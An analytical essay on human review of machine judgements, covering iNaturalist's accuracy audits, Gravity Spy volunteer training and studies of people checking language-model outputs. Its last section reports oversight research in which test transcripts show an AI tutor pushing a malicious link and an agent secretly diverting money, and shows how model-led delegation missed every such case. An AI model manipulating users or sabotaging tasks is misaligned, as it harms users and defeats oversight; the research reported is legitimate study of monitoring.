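Only a little over half of the records in a sample are Research Grade. iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* reports that the first round had 534 such records, of which 13 were incorrect and 14 uncertain. Eight of the 13 had a name from the wrong branch of the taxonomic tree, three had a more precise name than the photograph could support, and two combined photographs of different organisms. From those two, iNaturalist made a very rough estimate that about 350,000 records on the site had the same fault. It gave users a way to flag them, which also helps keep mislabelled pictures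 out of the model's training data.

### What to do with the uncertain records

Between the first round and December 2025, the share of correct records fell by four points. The share of incorrect records also fell, from 2% to 1%, while the uncertain share grew from 3% to 8%. iNaturalist contacted about 1,000 fewer validators than before, which may be why more records went without a verdict.

The December sample had about 5,500 Research Grade records, of which 76 were incorrect and roughly 450 uncertain. The error rate would be 1.4% if all the uncertain records were right and 9.5% if all were wrong. If a quarter were wrong, it would be 3.4%, more than twice the rate based on the 76 known errors alone. The bounds can be too wide to be useful. Early in the first round, when validators had reached 68% of the sample, the bounds on the accuracy of all records were 59.8% and 98.1%.

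iNaturalist says that uncertain records are ones that no qualified validator reviewed in time, and that many are almost certainly correct. The second part is probably right. The first doesn't fit its own scoring rule, which also puts conflicts and hesitant answers in this category. In the first round, only three of the 14 uncertain Research Grade records lacked an answer. Validators couldn't rule out other species on seven, and they contradicted each other on four.

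Some reviewers who give uncertain verdicts may firmly disagree with the existing name. Commenting on the announcement of the first round, dianastuder wrote that some reviewers choose the non-disputing option even when they are sure the name is wrong, because an explicit objection can count against names they never meant to reject. Good records can also get uncertain verdicts. A participant in *Accuracy Experiment*, a thread about the sixth round in early 2026, had seen validators confirm good records only to genus because the subspecies wasn't their local one.

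### Why the average says little about fungi

A random sample of records contains mostly common species, because people mostly photograph those. In the first round, half of the 1,000 records belonged to taxa with more than about 16,000 observations, and only 132 belonged to taxa with fewer than 1,000 observations.

Suppose 95% of a site's records are of easy species, with 97% accuracy, and the other 5% are of difficult species, with 70% accuracy. Overall accuracy is 95.7%. If accuracy on the difficult species fell to 50%, overall accuracy would drop by only one point, which is too small to detect reliably in a sample of 1,000 records.

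The larger samples do show weak groups. In the March 2024 round, iNaturalist (2024) found that 81% of Research Grade records of common European fungi were correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 91%. For rare North American insects, the estimate after December 2025 was 76%, with an interval of 64% to 85%, from 74 records collected over several rounds. The remaining records include uncertain ones as well as errors. But a researcher who relied on the site-wide figure to map rare insects would still be far too confident in the records.

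Many groups have no useful estimate yet. The first two rounds together included only five Research Grade records of rare African insects, so the estimate of their accuracy ranged from 15% to 95%. After four rounds and 12,464 Research Grade records, *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) concluded that iNaturalist would probably have to sample rare taxa deliberately. One validator had already suggested a compromise that would still sample common species more often than rare ones, but by a much smaller margin. A sample of 10,000 might then include five mallards instead of 25.

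Another remedy is to report two averages, as iRecord, a British site for wildlife records, does for its image classifier. Skinner and Hutchinson's *Image recognition in iRecord* reports that the classifier's accuracy on moth images was 92% when every image counted equally, but only 80% when every species did.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how specific a name is. A record filed as "plants" is correct if it shows any plant, so iNaturalist calculates precision separately, as one divided by the number of species within the name. In the first round, precision averaged 99% for Research Grade records but 75% once "Needs ID" records were included. Experts who worked through plant records from Western Australia refined more than 2,400 broad names to species, according to Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia*. If the broad names were right, an audit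 of accuracy alone would have counted most of those records as correct before the experts refined them.

### Validators who can see the answer

When iNaturalist published its first results, several users objected that the validators had seen the existing names and might have just agreed with them. Loarie replied that a blind test would matter for measuring the validators' skill, but not the records' accuracy. In the next round's discussion, he added that this assumed the criteria for choosing validators were good enough.

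Anchoring can undermine that assumption. A specialist who would normally leave a spiny *Sinea* nymph at genus might accept *spinipes* if two people have already suggested it. iNaturalist also argued that validators' mistakes could lower the measured accuracy as easily as raise it. That may be true of careless clicks, but anchoring pulls validators towards the existing name, so it leads them to confirm wrong records.

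Hiding the name can also distort the estimated error rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records are wrong. Validators who can see the names accept 15 of the wrong ones and make no other mistakes, so they report an error rate of 3.5%. Blind validators reject all 50 wrong names but, without the observers' notes, also misidentify 38 of the 950 correct records, so they report 8.8%. The true rate is 5%, so running both audits would at least give a range that contains it.

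iNaturalist's results don't show how large the effect is. The fairest comparison with the blind figure of 92% is the first open round with "Needs ID" records included, where 90% were correct, 5% incorrect and 5% uncertain. That gives no sign of heavy anchoring, but the two studies were seven years apart and used different samples and scoring rules, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. Validators contradicted each other on only 1.6% of records in the first round and 1.2% in the second. But they could read each other's answers, and one admitted to having told another that a name was out of date.

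A user suggested a direct test in which two groups would identify the same difficult records, but only one group would see the existing names and the model's suggestions. iNaturalist kept the names visible in the rounds that followed.

The way iNaturalist chooses validators is another problem, because three successful identifications are a low bar. Loarie acknowledged that people could reach it by luck or by using the model's suggestions. One validator received a record of the genus *Diplotaxis* although they had previously identified the genus only in their own three observations. They had taken those names from the model and couldn't verify them, so the model had helped to qualify someone who checked its work.

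Another validator pointed out that people qualify to audit a species by having used its name successfully. If one group of reviewers is too quick to write *spinipes*, its members are also the most likely to receive *spinipes* records to audit, while specialists who identify such insects only to genus may not qualify.

Geography can also make people look more expert than they are. In *Add geographical boundaries for accuracy experiments (Experiment 0.6)*, a participant from Tasmania explains that some genera have only a few species on the island, so those species are easy to name there. The site then sent this person records from mainland Australia, which has more lookalikes. Validators who recognise the problem can answer with the genus, which adds to the uncertain records, but others may confirm a wrong species.

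### When the answer key comes from the crowd

The audits measure the accuracy of names on the site, but the accuracy figures for iNaturalist's model come from a different test. iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* explains that staff compare the model's answers with the accepted names on 1,000 random Research Grade records from each major group. *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* confirms that they do not compare the answers with any expert standard.

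This test is partly circular, because an earlier version of the model may have suggested the names. If it suggested the wrong species and two people agreed, a later version gets a point for repeating the mistake and loses one for giving the right answer.

The effect on the average has a limit. The model's agreement with the accepted names can differ from its true accuracy only on records where the accepted name is wrong, so

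difference between measured and true accuracy ≤ share of accepted names that are wrong

For Research Grade as a whole, the errors found in December 2025 could produce a difference of up to 1.4 percentage points. If every uncertain record were also wrong, the difference could reach 9.5 points overall and 19 points for common European fungi. Circularity therefore matters most in the difficult groups, where people also have the most reason to use the model.

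The choice of test records may matter more. If the model suggests the wrong species and a reviewer disagrees, the record may stay at genus level and never enter the test. In *Computer vision performance summary data*, a user objects that most records in complex groups never reach species level, so a test limited to Research Grade leaves them out. The February 2024 audit found that 79% of "Needs ID" records were correctly identified, compared with 97% of Research Grade ones. The model probably also does worse on "Needs ID" records, though the audit didn't test this.

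iRecord has a similar problem. Its verifiers accept, correct or reject the records that people submit. For the 2026 evaluation, Skinner and Hutchinson ran a classifier from Naturalis, the Dutch natural history museum, on more than 6.2 million images from accepted records. Its first suggestion matched the accepted species 83% of the time, and one of its first three did so 89% of the time.

Accepted records with openly licensed photographs also train the classifier, and Skinner and Hutchinson don't describe keeping the training images out of the test. Classifiers usually do better on images they were trained on, so the 83% may be too high. The test can still expose serious weaknesses, as it did with mosses and liverworts, where the classifier's first suggestion was right for only 14% and 10% of images, respectively.

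Galaxy Zoo's figure of about 99% isn't circular in this sense, because its volunteers never saw the network's predictions. But it measures agreement with volunteers who largely agreed among themselves, so a network's answer counts as correct when it repeats a mistake they shared, such as calling some discs smooth in Galaxy Zoo 2.

### How a wrong suggestion can reach the next model

If the model suggests a wrong name and two people accept it, that name can be used to train a later version unless somebody objects before iNaturalist exports the training data. The version released on 7 January 2026 used an export from 16 November, so a correction made in early December had to wait for the next version.

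A misidentified photo does more harm when the species has few other photos. iNaturalist trains on at most 1,000 photos of a common species and picks a new selection for each version of the model. The western honey bee has more than 400,000 observations, so a misidentified photo of one has at most about a 1 in 400 chance of being selected. A species that has only just entered the model has around 100 photos, so 15 misidentified ones would make up 15% of the examples the model learns from for that species.

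Corrections are the main defence against wrong accepted answers. They change the labels in the next export, and sometimes they leave a taxon with so few records that it drops out of the model. iRecord sends its images to Naturalis once a year, so the classifier can learn from verifiers' corrections in the next round.

But someone has to find the errors first. An error rate of 1.4% among the 107.7 million Research Grade records that iNaturalist had in January 2024 would mean about 1.5 million wrong names, and the audits find a few dozen at a time. iNaturalist also lets users search for records that its location model rates as unusual. A user who commented on iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations* had checked the 20 most unusual records in Alaska and thought 18 were probably errors and two might be real discoveries. The search could catch a European blowfly recorded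 in Ohio, but not one American *Sinea* species mistaken for another that lives in the same place. The location model also learns from the site's records, so enough uncorrected errors in one area could make the wrong species seem normal there.

iNaturalist has measured how many Research Grade names are wrong, but its published results don't separate the errors that began as suggestions from those that people made themselves. It is plausible that the model makes some errors more common over time, as it may have done with *Sinea*. In 2024, iNaturalist reported that the model's average accuracy was holding steady while it added about 1,000 taxa a month. That is reassuring about the average, but the test would miss this particular problem, because the same wrong names could appear in both the training data and the answer key.

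iNaturalist could look up how many of the 76 wrong records from December 2025 carry the suggestion icon, but the icon can't show whether a suggestion caused the error. A better test would withhold suggestions from some observers at random and compare the error rates among the names that others later confirm.

iRecord is collecting more useful data than the icon provides. Since March 2025, its app has logged what the classifier suggested, whether the recorder chose the same name, and whether the verifier accepted, corrected or rejected it. Verifiers have so far judged records without seeing the classifier's results. iRecord plans to show them those results, alongside warnings about species that are out of range or hard to identify. This may help verifiers catch more errors, but their agreement with the classifier will then be weaker evidence that it was right.

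## Can the supply of skilled reviewers keep up with the machine?

Finding wrong names in difficult groups takes people who know those groups, and iNaturalist has far more photographers than reviewers. In early 2022, 92% of its 2.5 million users only uploaded observations. The City Nature Challenge, an annual event for recording urban wildlife, mostly on iNaturalist, shows a similar imbalance. In 2026, 106,354 people made three million observations and 27,642 people made identifications, or about 109 observations for each identifier, according to City Nature Challenge's *CNC 2026 Global Results Infographic* (2026). Of those observations, 40% reached Research Grade.

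Even among volunteers who classify images, a few do most of the work. Gravity Spy is a Zooniverse project in which volunteers classify noise from gravitational-wave detectors. Zevin, Jackson and colleagues (2023) report in *Gravity Spy* that volunteers make an average of 235 classifications before leaving, but the median is two. They put the Gini coefficient of participation at 0.85, where 0 means everyone contributes equally and 1 means one person does everything. If a volunteer who would have made 2,000 more classifications leaves, the project loses as much work as a thousand median volunteers would do.

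When iNaturalist was still testing its automated suggestions, a species took an average of 18 days to receive a positive identification, according to Canadian Geographic. An observer can now attach a species name in seconds, but a second person still has to confirm it. lynnharper, who organised a volunteer drive to reduce the backlog in New England, writes in *90234 and the glorious conclusion* that the number of plant records there with a species name awaiting confirmation almost doubled in two years. She attributes this to observers joining faster than identifiers. Suggestions probably add to the backlog too, because they let people who know no plant names upload records at species level, but the count alone isn't enough to tell how much.

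### What the busiest identifiers say

In December 2025, iNaturalist surveyed people who had each made at least 2,000 identifications, and nearly 2,500 answered. WA Naturalists' Club's *iNaturalist in Action* (2026) reports that the difficulty they cited most was poor evidence, such as blurry photos that nobody could identify. They also felt overwhelmed by the number of records, wanted more active identifiers, and complained about the time it takes to correct the model's wrong suggestions. Most still enjoyed the work, and the most common rating was 8 out of 10. Their top reason for identifying, with 1,522 votes, was to learn and become a better naturalist.

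The survey left out anyone who gave up after 500 identifications, so these ratings come from people who stayed. One participant in *Blog Post Discussion* had cut their identifying to a minimum, partly because observers who didn't know what they had photographed could get Research Grade by agreeing with the first species name someone offered.

The survey is also a weak guide to how much work the model's errors cause. Respondents ranked a list of difficulties, including "Too many Computer Vision identifications to correct", but weren't asked how many hours they spent on each. Some complained that they had to rank things that were no problem for them, while the list omitted notifications, which they considered the biggest problem. One participant suspected that people who identify arthropods, worms or fungi would rank the model's errors especially high. That would fit the complaints about *Sinea*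 and blowflies, but an overall ranking wouldn't show differences between groups.

Another participant noticed that few respondents had joined recently. About 230 a year had joined between 2020 and 2023, compared with 150 in 2024 and 75 in 2025. People who joined in 2025 had a year at most to reach 2,000 identifications, so there would be fewer respondents from recent years even if recruitment were steady. The drop could also mean that iNaturalist is failing to attract new identifiers. A fairer comparison would count how many people from each year's intake reached 2,000 within three years of joining.

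### Five thousand beginners

iNaturalist began its first "ID-a-thon", a five-week drive to recruit identifiers, on 15 December 2025. Each week had a theme, such as plants or winged insects, and the site published sheets explaining how to tell broad groups apart. Users discussing the published results in *ID-a-thon Impact* report that the site gained about 5,000 new identifiers and that the number of "Unknown" records, which nobody had yet placed even in a broad group, fell by a third.

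The drive may not explain the whole increase, because it took place in the northern winter, when many users stay indoors. One of them made more than 7,200 identifications in early 2026 without taking part. Comparing the drive with the previous winter wouldn't isolate its effect, because the site grows every year. Another user proposed measuring the change from the month before the drive and comparing it with the change between the same months in earlier years. Someone else asked how many of the newcomers would still be active after a month, six months or a year. That number matters more than the initial 5,000, because most volunteers leave Gravity Spy quickly.

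Beginners can help before they know any species. If a beginner moves a record from "Unknown" to "flowering plants", a botanist is more likely to find it. One participant described refining an old record and finding, minutes or hours later, that someone more knowledgeable had refined it further.

But most of the remaining work is difficult. A participant in *Blog Post Discussion* counted 33 million records waiting at genus level, including 13 million plants and 11 million insects. Shared equally, that would be 6,600 for each of the 5,000 newcomers, and a beginner's knowledge helps least in getting from genus to species. Some of these records will never be identified to species because the photographs don't show enough. Reviewers do better in some places than others. The same participant found that 60% of African plant records were Research Grade, and credited the many good botanists working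 on them.

### Fifty experts in Western Australia

Thomas Mesaglio and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 50 experts to work through more than 10,000 plant records from three national parks in Western Australia, one park each week. According to Botany One, the experts produced more than 5,000 new Research Grade records, or about 100 each. They also added 183 species to the lists for the three regions.

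Most of the gain came from confirming and refining names. About 7,000 records already had a species name, and 92% of those names were right, so only about 560 needed correcting. Of the wrong names, 83% were at least in the right genus. The errors were concentrated in groups such as *Geleznowia*, where 28.9% of the names were wrong. Until 2020 this genus had only one species, so anyone who recognised the genus also knew the species. Taxonomists now recognise seven in Western Australia. More votes from people who learned the old classification wouldn't correct these errors. Some experts even corrected names they had given to their own herbarium specimens.

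The corrected records can also teach other people. Western Australia has about 11,000 native vascular plant species but no complete flora, the reference work that would describe them all. For species with few good field photographs, beginners can compare their own finds with records that experts have identified.

This approach can't handle the routine load. At 100 records per expert, the 33 million records waiting at genus level would take 330,000 contributions. The experts also knew the local flora, and many groups and regions have no comparable experts. A short campaign makes most sense where a conservation decision depends on the data, or where a few hundred reliable names would help many later reviewers.

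### How Gravity Spy trains volunteers

Gravity Spy uses a model to help train skilled reviewers. It works with data from LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves. LIGO measures changes of about 10⁻¹⁸ metres in the length of its four-kilometre arms, so small ground movements or equipment faults can cause bursts of noise called glitches, which occur about once per minute of observing. Some look like real gravitational-wave signals. Volunteers see each glitch as a spectrogram, a plot of signal strength at each frequency over time, and assign it to a type such as "whistle" or "koi fish".

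Galaxy Zoo and the camera-trap projects save people's time by giving them fewer easy images. Gravity Spy deliberately gives easy images to beginners:

1. The model estimates how likely each image is to belong to each type.
2. A new volunteer sees images that the model has confidently assigned to one of two distinctive types. She picks one of the two or "none of the above".
3. Experts have already labelled some of the images, 40% of them at first. After each of these, she learns whether she agreed with the experts. Their share falls as she gets more of them right.
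4. Once she is reliable on every type at her level, she moves up. The levels offer two, six, ten and finally 22 types, according to Zooniverse (2020).
5. At the top levels she gets images that the model is unsure about, including some that may belong to no known type.

The original design, which Zevin, Coughlin and colleagues (2016), in *Gravity Spy*, describe, measures her reliability on type c as

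reliability = images of type c she labelled correctly / all images of type c she labelled

If a volunteer recognises 18 of 20 whistles, her reliability on whistles is 0.9, and she must pass the threshold for every type of glitch before she can advance. Unlike a user's weight on Pl@ntNet, this score falls when she makes mistakes. Scoring each type separately is practical because the project has about 20 types, while Pl@ntNet has thousands of species.

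The training uses images that the project needs classified anyway. Crowston, Østerlund and Lee point out in *Blending Machine and Human Learning Processes* that separate exercises would waste the work newcomers do during training, and many never contribute any other. Beginners' answers also check the model's confident labels, which people never see when a project sends them only uncertain cases.

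The project had planned to promote volunteers for agreeing with the model's most confident labels, to avoid spending their time on images with known answers. But the model was confidently wrong about certain glitches, so a volunteer who spotted the mistake would have lost credit. The team used expert-labelled images instead. Measuring reviewers' skill therefore takes some expert time too.

### Does the staged training work?

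Jackson, Østerlund and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching Citizen Scientists to Categorize Glitches using Machine Learning Guided Training*, tested the system on 386 volunteers. One group went through the levels, and the other had all the types from the start:

| Average per volunteer | Staged training | All types at once |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 54% |
| Images classified | 228 | 121 |
| Sessions | 2.5 | 2 |

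The 36-point gap in accuracy probably overstates how much the staged group learned. Someone guessing between two types will be right about half the time, but with 20 types only about one time in 20. The staged group also started with clear images, while the other group got images of every difficulty. If the averages cover everything each group classified, part of the gap comes from the easier task. A fair comparison of learning would have both groups classify the same images, with all the types available.

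The difference in images classified is also less certain than it looks, because the median volunteer makes two classifications, so a few enthusiasts can greatly raise a group's average. Still, the results are some evidence against the worry that staged training bores people or drives them away.

Some volunteers have moved beyond sorting images and drafted more than 30 proposals for new types of glitch, several of which LIGO has adopted. Volunteers and LIGO scientists independently discovered one type, which the volunteers named "Crown". Models trained on the volunteers' examples performed about as well as those trained on the scientists' examples. Another type, "Paired Doves", resembles the signal from merging black holes or neutron stars, so recognising it helps prevent false detections.

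But Zevin and colleagues report that the scientists didn't have enough time to review all these proposals, and that some volunteers waited many months for an answer. The project trained physics students to help, but they soon got busy or moved on. Some volunteer moderators knew as much about the detectors as the students and even some of the scientists, but they lacked formal training and access to LIGO's internal resources. The project now had enough people to classify glitches but too few with the authority to accept a new type.

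### Do suggestions teach people or replace their practice?

Gravity Spy's beginners choose a type themselves and then find out whether they were right. On iNaturalist, a beginner can start with the model's answer. She may learn from it by looking up the name and comparing what she finds with her photograph, or she may accept it and learn nothing about how to recognise the species. The validator who qualified to audit *Diplotaxis* by repeating the model's names had a record of success but lacked the identification skill that the record was supposed to measure.

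People on the site seem to learn from each other. Several participants in *ID-a-thon Impact* said they had learned to recognise new groups, and one especially valued corrections that explained what they had missed. Experts can't write such explanations for every beginner, so iNaturalist has tried to reuse the ones they have already written. It collected 1.27 million remarks and comments from 28 prolific identifiers and four staff members, and had a language model summarise them as identification tips (iNaturalist, 2025).

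After filtering, only 173 species had at least 50 useful remarks from at least three people. The demonstration covered 150 of them, while iNaturalist's image model covered more than 112,000 taxa soon afterwards. The tips could also mislead people outside the area the remarks came from. One contributor's remarks on the common garter snake described the red heads of snakes on the Californian coast, but east coast snakes look different. iNaturalist has since shifted to building a search tool that finds the original remarks without rewriting them, according to a passage that users quote in *Is the iNat directorship taking iNat in the right direction*. It also plans to test tips for taking more identifiable photos, which would address the identifiers' main complaint.

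Suggestions might also reduce the supply of experts by making the work feel pointless. In 2016, the year Gravity Spy opened to the public, Zevin and colleagues thought that showing volunteers the model's confidence might improve their accuracy, but might also discourage them if the model's classifications differed from theirs or made their help seem unnecessary. They proposed experiments on this but hadn't yet run any. In the discussion of iNaturalist's tips, one identifier wrote that reading about AI being better and faster lowered their motivation, and that they feared endlessly correcting a program instead of interacting with people. A staff member replied that human identifications would always be useful. Another user hoped that the model would free people from sorting millions of unknowns, but many beginners start with those records.

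None of this evidence measures how suggestions affect skill over time. The bumblebee study compared people's accuracy with and without suggestions, so it can't show how well people who had used suggestions would do without them. The Gravity Spy experiment tested the order in which people saw different types of glitch, rather than the effect of showing them an answer first. The evidence from the ID-a-thon is participants' own descriptions of their progress.

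iNaturalist could test the effect on beginners by withholding suggestions from a random half of its new users for six months, and then asking both halves to identify the same photographs unaided. To find out whether experienced identifiers lose skill, it would need to hide the suggestions and existing names on a few of their records every month, and follow their accuracy for several years. Both tests would need to keep track of people who quit. If suggestions drove away the least confident beginners, the remaining ones could score higher even if nobody had learned anything.

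## Do the same patterns appear when people check language models?

Researchers studying AI oversight have used language models to run the kind of controlled comparison that the platforms lack. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check the same 1,918 sentences, then varied which sentences people received and what they saw. The researchers were looking for complementarity, meaning that people and AI together are more accurate than either alone.

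### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as ground truth.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts in steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, dropped the badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, so it ranged from 50% to 100%. These confidence scores were fairly well calibrated.

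The human raters came from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid participants. They had no special training in fact-checking but could search the web. A single rater was right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of the roughly five people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority vote. The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority otherwise. This sent 280 sentences to people, or 15% of the set. On those, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The benefit of routing is

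gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)

which here is 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 points. That raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people also saw the AI's search results and quotes, their majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the 1.6-point gain, so some of that gain may be luck. But other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on using exactly 62%.

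The AI's confident errors are a more serious limit. It got about 236 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of those were among the 280 sent to people, so even flawless raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Using the camera-trap classifier's confidence to choose cases for review would have caught most of its errors, but people would have had to check about twice the share of cases.

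### Ten ways to show the AI's work

Next, the researchers divided their raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output and were warned that it could be misleading. The table shows how the groups did on the 280 doubtful sentences when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong. "No clear change" means the difference from the unaided group could easily be due to chance.

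| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
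| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse (about 45%) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse |
| Debate between two outputs | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict with a supporting argument or confidence score. They also did somewhat worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw a verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, but these differences were not statistically significant.

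The version with evidence, reasoning and a verdict helped most when the AI was right but lowered accuracy substantially when it was wrong. (The 45% is calculated from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.) In the break-even condition, G was about 15 points and L about 16, so the AI had to be right on at least 53% of the sentences for this display to help. It was right on 60.5%, and the net gain was only about two points. Quoted evidence without a verdict had a smaller G of 8 points but no loss, and it raised overall accuracy by six points.

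The best display therefore depends on which cases reach people. If G and L stayed the same, the fuller display would work better than quoted evidence once the AI was right on more than about 74% of cases. Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller displays worked better on sentences where the AI was more confident. But the AI alone did even better on those sentences, so a system with routing wouldn't send them to people.

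The reason the same AI's evidence did no harm when its verdict was wrong may be that a wrong verdict can rest on a good quote. Suppose a sentence gives a drug's usual adult dose as 40 mg, and the AI declares it accurate after finding a page that recommends 40 mg for children. A rater who sees the verdict may stop there, but one who sees only the quote has to compare it with the sentence, and may notice the word "children". The bumblebee users could make a similar check against the photograph.

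Raters took longer when they saw evidence, perhaps because they opened the linked pages. They took longest with the raw search results, which didn't help them, so the AI's selection of quotes seems to have been the useful part.

The study classed the AI as right or wrong by its verdict, not its evidence, so some of the quotes in the "wrong" column may have been accurate and relevant. We can't tell from this result how raters would do with quotes that an AI had chosen to mislead them.

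In the debate condition, raters saw two full AI outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The debate had a single round, with no replies. Raters no longer over-relied on the AI, but they also stopped benefiting from it. Their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the unaided group's 67.3%. They could no longer tell which verdict the AI favoured, so they had to judge the arguments themselves. They also had twice as much text to read as in the next longest condition, and may have ignored it. The researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of debate.

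Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. In a separate test, raters who got at least 80% right earned a bonus equal to their hourly rate. Unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on them than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

### When the raters get better

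Jain and colleagues later ran another wave with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unaided individual accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. On the 280 doubtful sentences, it rose from 67.3% in the ten-group experiment to 74.1%.

Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference. When raters saw the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence together, their accuracy on the doubtful sentences now fell to 70.0%, about four points below their unaided accuracy. People who can already find good evidence gain less from an assistant that finds it for them, but they can still defer to a wrong verdict.

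This wave also casts some doubt on how much of the 91.3% came from the evidence. To collect enough votes for that figure, the researchers had invited back everyone who had taken part before, then compared the result with the 89.3% from the first wave, when raters had less practice. When both groups were practised, routing reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence. The ten-group experiment better supports the claim that evidence helps beginners, because its groups worked at the same time.

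Expertise doesn't stop people from over-relying on AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared trained tutors with Prolific participants on decisions about tutoring. On the cases the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestions were wrong more often than people who saw none. When they saw only the AI's label, tutors were wrong on 66% of those cases and Prolific participants on 75.5%.

### A harder test with nine kinds of question

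Rishub Jain also directed a second study that tried to reproduce the benefit of routing on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, took 1,886 questions from nine sources and gave them to 420 Prolific participants and to GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI. They left one source, a set of short factual questions, out of the routing tests because the model got 98.3% of it right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to adjust the confidence scores and choose thresholds, and tested routing on the other 952:

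| Source | Task | Human majority | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Find facts on the web | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long stories | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench | Solve reasoning puzzles | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in many fields | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda | Spot an assistant manipulating a user | 83.3% | 81.7% |
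| SHADE-Arena | Spot an AI agent secretly sabotaging its task | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies | Spot an assistant defending false answers | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| All eight | | 49.9% | 68.9% |

The best routing rule was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 percentage points more than the AI alone. That is a gain of four questions out of 952, three of them from FACTS Search. Xu and colleagues estimate that a study of this size had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result is hard to distinguish from no gain.

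People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, or about 85. Perfect routing would have raised accuracy further, to nearly 78%, but the actual rules left between 93% and 99% of questions to the AI.

The errors also followed patterns that a better routing rule might use. On FACTS Search, the 12 questions that only people got right each needed a single lookup, while the AI was better at chaining several facts. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed when an assistant steered a conversation towards getting someone's email address, and the AI noticed suspicious links. But the researchers found these patterns by reading the questions afterwards, and haven't tested a routing rule based on them.

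Participants in this study could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. Some of their answers may therefore have repeated a language model's mistakes, which would make people look less complementary to AI than they are.

### Two suggestions, or a list of subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the 122 test questions where the model was least confident. In the first, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. With majority voting, accuracy rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

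On the 46 questions the AI got right, the suggestions raised accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the overall gain therefore came from correct suggestions.

Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, although the suggestions didn't lower participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong. Participants adopted a suggestion in 61% of the cases where the AI's main answer was wrong, so they were a poor check on the AI. Sometimes they still got the right answer, because they chose the second suggestion and it was correct. At other times they seemed to favour the first suggestion even though the second was correct, much as the radiologists did with a ranked list of diagnoses.

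The suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to verify, for example by pointing participants to something they had missed in a long story. They did harm on some tedious questions that careful people had answered correctly without help, apparently because a wrong suggestion let participants skip the work.

The second kind of help was subtask delegation. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them, and passed a person those where its confidence was below 80%. It then combined all the answers into a final one. This worked for questions that needed several independent lookups. On the 20 low-confidence FACTS Search questions, the majority answer was right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI. On QuALITY, delegation also beat unaided people, but the model passed almost no subtasks to people, so they contributed little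 to the improvement.

Delegation got all 17 transcripts from the three deception sources wrong. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split the transcript into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. Its confidence was high on all 14, so it didn't ask a person about any of them.

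Guessing would have got about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so a score of zero suggests that the final step was no longer answering the question. People can't supply a missing judgement if the model selects their questions and none of them covers it. Similarly, Galaxy Zoo's rule for retiring plain galaxies did not account for gravitational lenses.

### Why routing helped in one study and barely in the other

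The gain formula explains much of the difference. In the first study, people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on its low-confidence sentences. In the second, the majority answer from people was right on 35.2% of the 122 low-confidence questions, while the AI was right on 37.7%. Sending all of those questions to people would have reduced overall accuracy by about 0.3 points.

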